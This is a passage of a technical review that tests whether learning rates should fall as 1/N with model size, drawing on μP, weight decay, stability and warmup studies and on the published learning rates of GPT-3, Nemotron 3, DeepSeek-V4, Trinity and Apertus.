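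The embedding rate accounted for most of μP's advantage. Keeping it constant across widths in the standard parametrisation removed the instabilities and gave smooth loss curves much like μP's. Making it fall as 1/n in μP brought the instabilities back. The tuned constants of Everett and colleagues fit this pattern, since they made the embedding rate nearly five times the hidden-layer rate at a width of 1,024.

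To compare parametrisations, Kalra and Barkeshli first divide out the main power of n and write ν for the base-2 logarithm of what remains of the learning rate. They then fit the final loss with

L = L∞ + An^(−α) + ½Cn^γ (ν − ν∞ − Bn^(−β))²

The first two terms describe the best loss at each width. The last is the cost of missing the best rate, which still drifts slightly as the model widens. Suppose an engineer ignores that drift and uses ν∞ at every width. The resulting cost, as a fraction of the loss that further widening could remove, scales as n^κ, with

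κ = α − 2β + γ

A negative κ means that this mistake matters less as models get wider. For μP, κ was about −2.6 and the formula fitted the measured losses closely. The third criterion is the loss at very large width compared with the best parametrisation tested, since a rate could transfer perfectly and still produce a poor model. Weight decay made the loss easier to fit, but with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, it made errors in the transferred rate increase the loss more.

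All 16 versions used a hidden-layer rate proportional to 1/n, so this experiment doesn't test that exponent, but it is evidence against any rule that lowers every parameter's rate equally. Even a 1/n reduction made training unstable when it was also applied to the embeddings, and the 1/N rule would reduce their rate much further.

### Weight decay and relative updates

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) challenge the 1/n rule more fundamentally in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They measure each update relative to the size of the weights it changes. If the weights double in size and a normalisation layer keeps the output the same, a step of the same absolute size changes the output half as much.

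The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights times an alignment ratio, which compares how well the update and the existing weights line up with the inputs. μP assumes that updates line up fully and existing weights line up only randomly, which makes the ratio proportional to √n. To keep the relative change in output constant as the width n grows, relative updates should then fall as 1/√n. Since the initial weights also have size 1/√n, the learning rate η has to fall as 1/n.

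Kosson and colleagues found that this assumption holds only briefly. In Llama-style models, the alignment ratio quickly dropped to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. After that, relative updates had to be the same size at every width to keep output changes equal.

They trace the drop partly to batch size. When a batch holds far more tokens than a layer has inputs, the other tokens' contributions to the update outweigh a token's own. Their batches had about a million tokens and their layers at most 6,144 inputs, so if the tokens were unrelated, the other tokens' contributions would be at least 13 times as large as a token's own. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens point in very similar directions, which keeps alignment high, but they become less similar as training continues. The weights also come to consist mostly of past updates, so they become about as well aligned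 with the inputs as the current update is.

Weight decay determines what happens to relative updates in the meantime. With a decay coefficient of λ, it reduces the squared length of the weights by about 2ηλ‖W‖² at each step. An update roughly perpendicular to the weights adds ‖ΔW‖². The weights stop growing or shrinking when these balance, which gives

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

Late in training, the relative update therefore depends only on the product ηλ, whereas at the start it depends on η and the initial weights. The table shows this for a model 16 times as wide as the one used for tuning.

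| Treatment of the wide model | Relative update at the start, compared with the narrow model | Late in training | Did the best rate transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same η and λ, ordinary linear warmup | 4 times as large | equal | poorly |
| η divided by 16, same λ | a quarter | a quarter | poorly |
| η divided by 16, λ multiplied by 16 | a quarter | equal | well |
| Same η and λ, extra warmup factor starting at 1/16 | a quarter | equal | well, with some tuning |

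The transfer results come from models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the comparison of decay rules used runs of 20 billion tokens. Only the last two treatments give the wide model smaller relative updates while alignment is high and equal ones after it drops. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's 1/n factor works in long runs mainly as additional warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. Lengthening the ordinary linear warmup from 10% to 50% of training did not have the same effect. An extra factor that rose roughly exponentially did work. It keeps the rate low for longer at the beginning.

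One objection is that Everett and colleagues found good transfer without any weight decay. Kosson and colleagues reply that without decay, the weights of normalised layers keep growing until they consist mostly of past updates. The size of the weights and the size of each update are then both proportional to the peak learning rate, so the ratio between them no longer depends on it. In their tests, transfer without weight decay was better than with a fixed λ but worse than with λ ∝ n.

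An experiment by Everett and colleagues also favours equal relative updates. They tried a version of Adam that multiplies each step by the current size of the weights, so η directly controls the relative update. For this optimiser, full alignment predicts a rate of 1/√n in the hidden layers, and no alignment predicts a constant one. At 26.8 billion parameters under the standard parametrisation, the constant rate reached a loss of 2.577, compared with 2.675 for the shrinking rate. The related optimiser Adafactor gave a less clear result, with a width exponent of −0.12 at 50,000 steps but −0.55 when wider models were trained for longer.

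Part of the apparent contradiction with the alignment measurements of Haas and colleagues comes from how they measure alignment. They divide a layer's output change by the largest change that an update with the same spectral norm could cause. For an update with random signs, both the actual change and this maximum grow as √n, so the ratio stays constant even without full alignment. However, they also report that the output changes themselves had the predicted sizes in transformers trained with Adam. Their alignment runs lasted about 2,000 batches, compared with roughly 19,000 in a 20-billion-token run by Kosson and colleagues, so alignment may have had less time to fade.

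The weight-decay results cast more doubt on the explanation for μP than on its use. Kosson and colleagues regard μP with λ ∝ n as a valid practical method, and it remained slightly more stable at high learning rates than their warmup schedules. Their findings are compatible with the embedding rate being important. They varied the scaling of the hidden and output layers but never lowered the embedding rate with width. Kalra and Barkeshli instead varied the embedding rate, keeping the hidden rate at 1/n and adjusting λ to match.

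The results make the learning-rate exponent ambiguous, because models can train well with a peak rate that falls as 1/n or one that stays constant, depending on weight decay and warmup. A list of peak learning rates from models of different sizes is therefore incomplete evidence unless it includes those settings.

### Normalised transformers

The normalised transformer, or nGPT, avoids this ambiguity by rescaling its weight vectors to length 1 before every step. The weights therefore cannot grow, and the model needs neither weight decay nor warmup. A vector of length 1 with n entries has typical entries of 1/√n, so a step of size η changes it by a relative amount proportional to η√n. Keeping this relative change the same at every width would require η ∝ 1/√n, and full alignment would require η ∝ 1/n.

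Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, measured alignment in these models and found it partial. They chose the midpoint, a rate proportional to n^(−3/4), for the hidden and output layers. Their embedding rate falls as n^(−1/2), because the entries of a unit-norm embedding vector also shrink as its dimension grows.

In 12-layer models trained for 80,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, the best base rate was essentially the same at every width under these rules. It did not transfer across widths in the original nGPT. The new rules also transferred somewhat better than μP's, but this comparison requires testing closely spaced learning rates, because exponents of −3/4 and −1 give rates that differ by only a factor of two over a 16-fold increase in width.

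In a second test, Shigida and colleagues increased depth along with width, used 20 tokens per parameter, and ran three random initialisations for each setting. They also made each block's initial contribution proportional to 1/depth and the learning rate proportional to the number of training steps to the power −1/3. The base rate again transferred, with losses equal to or slightly below those of the well-tuned original.

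### From width to parameter count

At fixed depth, halving a width exponent gives the exponent in N.

| Setting | Exponent in n | Exponent in N at fixed depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N rule | −2 | −1 |
| Everett and colleagues, one rate, 20 tokens per parameter | −1.18 | −0.59 |
| Full alignment, hidden layers | −1 | −0.5 |
| Everett and colleagues, one rate, 50,000 steps | −0.95 | about −0.48 |
| Shigida and colleagues, hidden layers | −0.75 | about −0.38 |
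| Shigida and colleagues, embeddings | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| No alignment, hidden layers | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Haas and colleagues, transformers with Adam, one rate | about −0.5 | about −0.25 |
| Kosson and colleagues, λ ∝ n | −1 | −0.5 |
| Kosson and colleagues, fixed λ and extra warmup | 0 | 0 |
| Kalra and Barkeshli, embeddings | 0 | 0 |

For small models, halving understates the exponent, because embedding tables grow only in proportion to n. The widest model of Everett and colleagues was 128 times as wide as the narrowest but had only 2,700 times as many parameters, rather than 128², or about 16,000. Measured against total parameters, the exponent of −0.95 therefore becomes −0.58. The steeper −1.18, which comes from a narrower range of models, becomes nearly −0.8. This is the closest result to the 1/N rule, but part of the decline in learning rate comes from training the larger models for longer.

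If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as n³, so the width exponent is divided by three instead of two to get the exponent in N. A width exponent of −3/4 then becomes −1/4. The exponent in N is more negative if the learning rate also has to fall with depth.

Under the rules of Shigida and colleagues, longer training also lowers the learning rate. If depth grows with width, the number of tokens grows with N, and the batch size stays fixed, the hidden layers' rate falls as N^(−1/4) because of width and as N^(−1/3) because of the longer run, for a total exponent of about −0.58. A single power law fitted to those models would have an exponent more than twice as large as width alone explains.

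## Stability limits during training, and whether every step must lower the loss

The fourth premise of the 1/N rule is that every step must lower the loss at the current curvature. Training runs can break this condition repeatedly and still end with a low loss. To see why, we need a second kind of limit, which describes what happens when an optimiser repeats its step many times.

### The classical limit and its version for Adam

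Take the loss λx²/2, with a single parameter x and curvature λ. The slope is λx, so gradient descent multiplies x by the same factor at every step:

x ← (1 − ηλ)x

The parameter approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. With λ = 10, a learning rate of 0.19 multiplies x by −0.9 at each step, so x alternates in sign but shrinks toward zero. A rate of 0.21 multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

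With many parameters, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit. In the two-parameter example the eigenvalues are about 10.5 and 1.5. The limit is therefore 0.19, which is why gradient descent worked at 0.1 and overshot badly at 0.3.

The one-step limit can be much higher than the classical limit of 2/λ, because an update mixes steep and flat directions. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) show in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* that for gradient descent, the curvature along the update is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. They also cite earlier experiments in which a single step did not raise the loss until η reached 40/λ, twenty times the classical limit.

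Adam's momentum raises the stability limit. When x jumps from side to side, successive gradients have opposite signs and mostly cancel in the running average, which is (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) as large as a single gradient, or 1/19 for β₁ = 0.9. The steps are then 19 times smaller, so the limit rises from 2/λ to 38/λ.

Let pᵢ be the divisor √v̂ + ε in Adam's update for parameter i. As long as the divisors change slowly, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum on a rescaled Hessian, whose entries are Hᵢⱼ/√(pᵢpⱼ). Training is then stable if

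largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian < (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

For β₁ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 38/η. According to Kalra and colleagues, weight decay lowers it by 19 times the decay coefficient. At η = 0.0003 and a coefficient of 0.1, the limit of about 127,000 falls by about 2.

This limit alone is compatible with the 1/N rule. If every slope has size γ and all the Hessian entries have size h and add up, the largest rescaled eigenvalue is hN/γ, and the learning rate must stay below 38γ/(hN). Momentum changes the constant but not the exponent of N. The objection to the fourth premise comes from how curvature changes during training.

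### Curvature rises to meet the learning rate

In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tracked the largest rescaled eigenvalue while Adam trained image classifiers, using the full dataset at every step. Their main network had five hidden layers of 200 units. At every learning rate they tried, the eigenvalue rose to about 38/η and then hovered there. That level is 760,000 at η = 0.00005 and 95,000 at η = 0.0004. Changing β₁ moved the level as the formula predicts, while lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 did not change it. They saw the same behaviour in three convolutional networks and with eight related optimisers, each with its own limit.

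On a quadratic loss with fixed divisors, crossing the limit would make the parameters swing ever more widely, but in these networks the swings died down on their own. Cohen and colleagues examined stretches of 200 steps to see how. Curvature rises until it crosses the limit, and then the parameters start to swing along the steepest direction and the gradients grow. Larger gradients increase Adam's divisors, which lowers the rescaled curvature until the swings die down and the cycle starts again. At a higher learning rate, the swings also moved the network to a region where the Hessian itself was flatter. The loss rises in some of these steps but falls over longer periods. One of the convolutional networks trained this way until its loss reached 0.05.

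Plain gradient descent has no divisors to adjust, so the curvature itself has to fall. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, explain this with a model that follows two quantities:

x ← (1 − ηλ)x

λ ← λ + η(a − bx²)

Here x is the displacement along the steepest direction, a measures how strongly training tends to increase the curvature λ, and b measures how strongly the swings reduce it. While x is small, λ rises. When λ passes 2/η, x starts to grow, and once x² exceeds a/b, λ falls until training is stable again. With a and b fixed, halving η doubles the curvature around which the model settles.

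A Hessian measured mid-run therefore partly reflects that run's learning rate. An engineer would calculate a limit of 0.0004 from the eigenvalue of 95,000 in the run at η = 0.0004, and might conclude that the network can't train any faster. The slower run of the same network would give a limit of 0.00005. Neither figure is the highest rate at which the network can train. The 1/N argument has the same weakness, because it treats the curvature h as a fixed property of the model.

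Setting the learning rate to its one-step limit throughout training is not the best policy. In an earlier experiment that Kalra and colleagues describe, this could beat a constant rate, but not an ordinary schedule that raises the rate at the start and lowers it later.

The learning rate still has a ceiling. Kalra and Barkeshli distinguish the rate at which instability begins from a higher one beyond which training cannot recover. Between the two, the loss spikes and comes back down. Above the higher rate, SGD's loss can grow to infinity, while Adam's stays close to its starting value. The fourth premise is therefore too strict, but a weaker version holds, in which the rate must stay below this ceiling. The ceiling could in principle fall as 1/N, and testing this requires comparing models of different sizes.

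### Small batches and low learning rates

Cohen and colleagues found the clearest pattern with full-dataset training, which nobody uses for language models. When they trained a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, on sampled batches, the eigenvalue almost reached 38/η with the largest batches but stayed further below it with smaller ones. This may be because noisy gradients make training unstable at lower curvature.

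At extremely low learning rates, the eigenvalue sometimes stopped short of the limit even without noise. When Adam's divisors were frozen at step 6,000 in one such run, the eigenvalue quickly climbed to the limit, so Adam's adjustments had apparently been holding it down. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that curvature rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle and the effective learning rate allows the rise.

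Large language models are trained on big batches, so their behaviour may be closer to the full-dataset case. Kalra and colleagues trained a transformer of about 100 million parameters with AdamW on batches of about a million tokens. The largest rescaled eigenvalue fell as the learning rate rose, stayed at the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate fell. Curvature along the actual updates followed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* studied Muon without momentum and found that larger batches brought successive updates closer to exact reversals of each other.

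### When the loss is not quadratic over a single step

All of these limits use the Hessian, which describes the loss accurately only near the current point. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, tested whether that region is large enough to contain a typical Adam step. They trained six small models, including transformers for modular arithmetic and for character-level prediction of Shakespeare's text, with many combinations of β₁ and β₂, and mapped which combinations produced recurring loss spikes.

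Spikes depend on both constants because β₂ controls how long past large gradients keep Adam's divisors large. While the gradients are small, the divisors shrink and the effective steps grow. Eventually the steps exceed the stability limit, the loss spikes, and the large new gradients raise the divisors again. A larger β₂ makes the divisors shrink more slowly.

The boundary between spiky and quiet training looked quite different in real models and on a quadratic loss:

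| Loss | Fitted boundary | β₂ above which spikes appear, for β₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, one parameter | 1 − β₂ = 15.6(1 − β₁)^3.07 | about 0.987 |
| Transformer for modular division | 1 − β₂ = 2.21(1 − β₁)^0.92 | about 0.73 |

At the common setting of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the quadratic model predicts training without spikes, but the transformer's boundary places this setting in the region where spikes occur. The boundary's exponent was between 0.75 and 1.05 for all six models, whereas the quadratic model gives 3. Losses that rise faster than a quadratic, such as |x|³, reproduced the nearly linear boundary.

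Tang and colleagues trace this to the shape of the cross-entropy loss. When a model is confident and correct, each wrong answer adds only about e^(−m) to the loss, where m is the right answer's lead in score over that wrong answer. The loss is then almost flat. But a small step can shrink some of these margins quickly, and the loss from those wrong answers grows exponentially as it does. The loss therefore forms a narrow quadratic valley with steep walls. Just before a spike in the modular-division model, the flat part was about as wide as a typical update.

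The Hessian at the bottom of such a valley underestimates how fast the loss rises within a single step, so the learning-rate limit it gives may be too high. The feedback between curvature and learning rate can instead make the limit look too low. The study varied only β₁ and β₂ within each model, so it doesn't show how the width of the valley changes with N.

### What warmup does

Almost all large runs begin with warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli varied the warmup length and the peak learning rate separately, for several kinds of network and for both SGD and Adam. Final performance depended mainly on the peak rate and only slightly on the warmup length. A longer warmup helped mainly by letting networks tolerate higher peak rates.

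Adam needs this help because its rescaled curvature starts very high. Some parameters have first gradients close to zero, and dividing by these values inflates the corresponding entries of the rescaled Hessian. In a small network under the standard parametrisation, the largest eigenvalue began at about a million. The peak rate in that experiment was 0.001, about 26 times the formula's limit of 0.000038. Under a simplified μP, the eigenvalue began at about 100,000, which was still too high for the peak rate of 0.003.

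Warmup gives the curvature time to fall, which it often does by itself early in training. If the learning rate reaches the stability limit first, the resulting instability lowers the curvature further. Without warmup, a large early spike can have lasting effects on Adam's updates, because the big gradients stay in the running average it divides by and make later steps too small. In some failed runs, whole layers produced only zeros. Adam's performance also declined at learning rates well below the one at which training failed, whereas SGD did best close to its limit. Adam's best learning rate could therefore scale with N differently from its stability limit.

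*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) derives a similar schedule by assuming that, early in training, the curvature is at most a constant plus a multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. The safe learning rate therefore rises as the loss falls. The resulting schedule has one adjustable constant and can match a tuned linear warmup.

Curvature may not be the whole explanation. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, point out that its numerical value can be arbitrary. If a normalisation layer cancels the scale of some weights, doubling those weights leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature by four. They instead studied the size of the early updates in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

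One cause of large updates is Adam's start-up correction for m, which assumes that successive gradients agree. If they are independent, the first update is about 4.4 times its usual size at β₁ = 0.9. Giving every update a fixed length removed this effect, but the model still benefited from warmup. Fixing the size of each update relative to the weights as well reduced the benefit. When momentum was also raised, training without warmup worked best. This fits the later finding that μP's 1/n factor acts partly as extra warmup, since both results concern early updates that change the network too much.

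Whichever explanation is right, a limit calculated at initialisation is a poor guide to the peak learning rate, because a model can later train at many times that limit if the rate rises gradually.

### Instabilities that appear in larger models

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, studied how the highest usable rate changes with model size. They trained transformers with AdamW for 100,000 steps at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. To compare models, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as the average of

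min(final loss, initial loss) − best loss

over seven rates in that range. The cap at the initial loss prevents a single diverging run from making the average infinite. For example, if the initial loss is 10.4 and the best loss is 3, a complete failure at one of the seven rates adds about 1.1 to the sensitivity.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reproduced two problems that other groups had met in very large models. In the first, queries and keys grow during training and the attention scores grow even faster. Each token then attends to only one other token, and training diverges. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them, a technique called QK-layernorm, prevents this. In the second problem, the output scores drift towards large negative values late in training. A small penalty called z-loss corrects the drift by keeping the logarithm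 of the sum of the exponentiated scores close to zero. Weight decay also prevented the drift in the larger models.

Without QK-layernorm, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as models grew. Wortsman and colleagues predicted one such divergence in advance. All runs with attention scores above 10,000 had diverged, and a curve fitted to smaller models suggested that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that value at η = 0.01. The model did diverge when they trained it at that learning rate.

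With QK-layernorm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at η = 0.3. This is strong evidence against a ceiling proportional to 1/N. If such a ceiling allowed 0.3 at 1.2 billion parameters, it would allow 150 for the study's 2.4-million-parameter model, and a typical step would then be thousands of times larger than the initial weights. Much of the decline in the ceiling without QK-layernorm therefore came from one part of the architecture rather than from the number of parameters itself.

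Even with these fixes, sensitivity to the learning rate rose with N, and it rose faster when models grew deeper than when they grew wider. The larger models needed a long warmup to remain stable at a learning rate of 0.3. μP kept the best learning rate the same as models grew, but it did not reduce sensitivity or remove the need for QK-layernorm. In the 4.8-billion-parameter model at η = 0.3, gradients became small enough for Adam's ε to matter, and reducing ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

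*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* extended the comparison to other optimisers, at sizes from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. After shifting the curves so that the best learning rates coincided, it found that Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum tolerated errors in the learning rate about equally well at each size, and that SGD tolerated them less well. If sign-like steps became especially fragile in high dimensions, we would expect SGD to tolerate these errors better than the others.

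### Curvature in language models of different sizes

A direct test of the 1/N rule would measure curvature in otherwise identical models of many sizes, each trained at several learning rates. Existing measurements cover only parts of this.

In OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, Kalra and colleagues saw curvature fall rapidly at first, then rise for the rest of the run as the learning rate came down. The feedback explanation predicts this rise, seen here in a model 70 times the size of their own transformer. But the two measurements don't give an exponent. For OLMo-2 they had only saved checkpoints to work from, so they rebuilt Adam's running averages over 100 steps, and they used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training. Both choices affect the level of curvature, though probably not its upward trend.

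In a more controlled test of width, *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue in networks of different widths under μP. At a fixed base learning rate, the eigenvalue changed in nearly the same way during training at every width, including in convolutional networks trained with Adam. This supports the width rule, because a base rate that is stable in a narrow network then stays stable in a wide one. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because if curvature rises until it meets a limit set by the learning rate, networks with the same base rate may end up with similar curvature for that reason alone.

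Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues in open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. Comparing these models can't isolate the effect of N, since they also differ in training data and learning-rate schedule. But the measurements also showed that keeping only the diagonal blocks of the Hessian sometimes gave errors as large as the quantity being estimated, even in medium-sized models. A learning-rate limit calculated from the blocks alone may therefore be too high.

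## Learning rates used in published large training runs

The controlled sweeps described so far stop at 26.8 billion parameters. Developers have trained models of up to 1.6 trillion, and their technical reports often list the peak learning rate. These runs differ in more than size, but the 1/N rule predicts such large changes in learning rate over this range that even rough comparisons can test it.

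### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists the settings of eight models trained with Adam on 300 billion tokens each. The table compares their learning rates with the rates that three scaling rules would give, each starting from the smallest model's rate. All rates are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Parameters | Width | Batch size (tokens) | Published rate | 1/N | 1/√N | 1/width |
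|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 768 | 0.5M | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 350M | 1,024 | 0.5M | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 760M | 1,536 | 0.5M | 2.5 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 1.3B | 2,048 | 1M | 2.0 | 0.58 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2.7B | 2,560 | 1M | 1.6 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6.7B | 4,096 | 2M | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 13B | 5,140 | 2M | 1.0 | 0.058 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 175B | 12,288 | 3.2M | 0.6 | 0.0043 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

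From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count rises 1,400-fold and the learning rate falls tenfold, which implies an exponent of log(1/10)/log(1,400), or −0.32. For the largest model, the 1/N rule gives about 4 × 10⁻⁷, 140 times lower than the rate OpenAI used. The 1/width rule stays within a factor of 1.6 of every published rate, although OpenAI chose these rates before anyone had worked out the width rules for Adam. Depth also increases, from 12 layers to 96. A rate proportional to 1/(width × depth), the steepest of the depth rules derived earlier, would be 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest model, 13 times too low.

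The decline is uneven. The learning rate halves between the first two models, which differ in size by a factor of 2.8, so the exponent for that step is −0.67. Over the remaining 500-fold increase in size, the exponent is −0.26.

Batch size rose with model size, which probably hides part of the decline, since larger batches usually allow a higher rate. If the rate should grow as the square root of the batch size, the 6.4-fold larger batch raised the largest model's rate by a factor of 2.5. With a constant batch size, the rate would then have fallen about 25-fold, giving an exponent of −0.45. Even if the rate should grow in direct proportion to batch size, the exponent would only be −0.57.

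Changes in batch size can have a large effect on the learning rate within a single model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run in which engineers raised the batch size of a 23-billion-parameter model in six steps, from about 1 million tokens to 25 million. At each step they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which multiplied it by 4.9 overall with no change in the parameter count.

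### Nine recent models

Most of the largest models now use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Only a small fraction of the model's parameters, called the active parameters, therefore process a given token.

Developers have published learning rates for three families of such models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Arcee AI's Trinity models. NVIDIA documents its family in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). DeepSeek gives its settings in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

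| Model | Year | Main optimiser | Total / active parameters | Width | Tokens | Batch size (tokens) | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 2026 | Muon | 6B / 1B | 1,024 | 10T | 17M, later 34M | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Trinity Mini | 2026 | Muon | 26B / 3B | 2,048 | 10T | 17M, later 34M | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | Muon | 400B / 13B | 3,072 | 17T | 101M, later 134M | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
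| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | AdamW | 31.6B / 3.6B | 2,688 | 25T | 25M | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | AdamW | 120.6B / 12.7B | 4,096 | 25T | 25M | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | AdamW | 550B / 55B | 8,192 | 20T | 25M | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | Muon | 284B / 13B | 4,096 | 32T | 75.5M | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | Muon | 1.6T / 49B | 7,168 | 33T | 94.4M | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
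| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | Muon | 552B / 8B or 16B | 5,120 | 45T | 100.6M | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Comparing learning rates across model families can be misleading. Trinity Large's learning rate is three times that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its weights move less per step. Arcee does not rescale Muon's updates, so a typical entry in the update to a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix has size 1/√3,072, or 0.018, and a weight moves by about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per step. DeepSeek rescales the typical entry to 0.18 to reuse AdamW's learning rates, so its weights move by about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵.

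### Nemotron 3

Nemotron 3 is the most direct recent test of the 1/N rule, because NVIDIA trained all three models with AdamW and the same batch size. From Nano to Ultra, the total parameter count grows 17-fold and the learning rate falls fourfold, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.49. The 1/N rule would have given Ultra a rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ that NVIDIA used.

This decline is steeper than 1/n, where n is the width. Ultra is 3.05 times as wide as Nano, so its rate under a 1/n rule would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. Depth may account for the difference, since Ultra has 108 layers and Nano has 52. Dividing that rate by the square root of the depth ratio gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, close to the actual rate.

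The exponent is −0.60 between Nano and Super, but NVIDIA also changed the recipe between those two models, switching most matrix multiplications to 4-bit numbers and adopting a new expert design. The exponent is −0.39 between Super and Ultra, which share a recipe.

The learning rate falls much more slowly with size in a series of smaller models with the Nemotron 3 Nano design. In *Training nGPT* (2026), the baseline models range from 1 to 30 billion parameters, all with 768 sequences per batch. Their rates fall from 0.0022 to 0.0012, an exponent of −0.18. The rate drops by exactly 0.0002 at each of the five steps up in size, which looks more like a rule of thumb than the result of six separate searches. The normalised versions of these models used a rate of C/√n, with the constant C halved between 4 and 30 billion parameters, so their rates fell faster than 1/√n.

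### DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as V4-Flash and a learning rate 26% lower, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of −0.17 in parameter count. The 1/N rule would have given V4-Pro a learning rate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. DeepSeek rescales Muon's steps to about the size of Adam's, so the comparison is still relevant to the rule.

Measured against width, the learning rate's exponent is −0.54. This is close to −1/2, the exponent that keeps the spectral norm of each step constant under rescaled Muon, as derived earlier. For a square matrix of the model's width n, that norm is about 0.18 × √n × η, which comes to 0.0031 for V4-Flash, 0.0030 for V4-Pro and 0.0033 for V4.1-Flash. These norms differ by only 10%, although the models' parameter counts differ more than fivefold. DeepSeek does not say it chose the rates to keep the norm constant, and three models could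 agree by chance.

Without rescaling, the width theory predicts that Muon's rate need not fall, and the Trinity models come close to this. Their Muon rate is the same for Nano and Mini and 20% lower for Large, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.05 over a 67-fold increase in parameters. The 1/N rule would have given Large a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about one-fiftieth of the rate Arcee used. Trinity separates parameter count from width unusually well, because Large is only three times as wide as Nano and gets most of its extra parameters from more and bigger experts.

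The headline rates slightly understate the decline. Sirovatka and colleagues multiply the rate for each matrix by

√max(1, fan-out/fan-in)

and report that this adjustment made the best rate transfer across widths. In the second matrix of each expert, the fan-out is 4 times the fan-in in Nano, twice in Mini and equal to it in Large. The actual rate for these matrices therefore falls from 0.002 to 0.0014 to 0.0008, and the exponent becomes −0.22. Large's final batch size was also four times that of the smaller models. Correcting for this with the square-root rule gives −0.38, still far from −1.

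Arcee's Trinity models use AdamW for the embedding and output layers, with a shared learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Nano and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Mini and Large. Between Nano and Large, μP would keep the embedding rate constant and divide the output rate by three. Arcee divided the shared rate by 1.5, which lies between those two adjustments.

### A family that falls as steeply as 1/N

The original learning rates of the Apertus models, from a Swiss academic collaboration, fit the 1/N rule closely. The peak rate was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 70-billion-parameter model. The rate fell 11-fold for about nine times as many parameters, which gives an exponent of −1.1.

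The developers later found that the larger model's learning rate was too low, at least for further training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they compared learning rates before continuing to train both models on new data. They kept the smaller model's rate but doubled the larger one's to 2 × 10⁻⁵, because the higher rate did better in these tests. With these rates, the exponent is −0.79. The best rate for continuing to train a model may differ from the best rate for starting one, so the tests don't show what rate the first run should have used.

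Apertus rates are also hard to compare with those of other families. *Apertus* (2025) describes training with AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to the update. This average has a weight of 8, so a step can be up to nine times as large as Adam's when gradients keep the same sign for thousands of steps. The developers also held the rate at its peak for most of the run and followed a guideline to set that peak at half the usual value for a cosine schedule. The schedule alone can therefore make the peak rates of two otherwise identical models differ by a factor of two.

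The table compares the exponents by total parameter count. The last column shows how much the exponent would change if one of the two rates were wrong by a factor of two.

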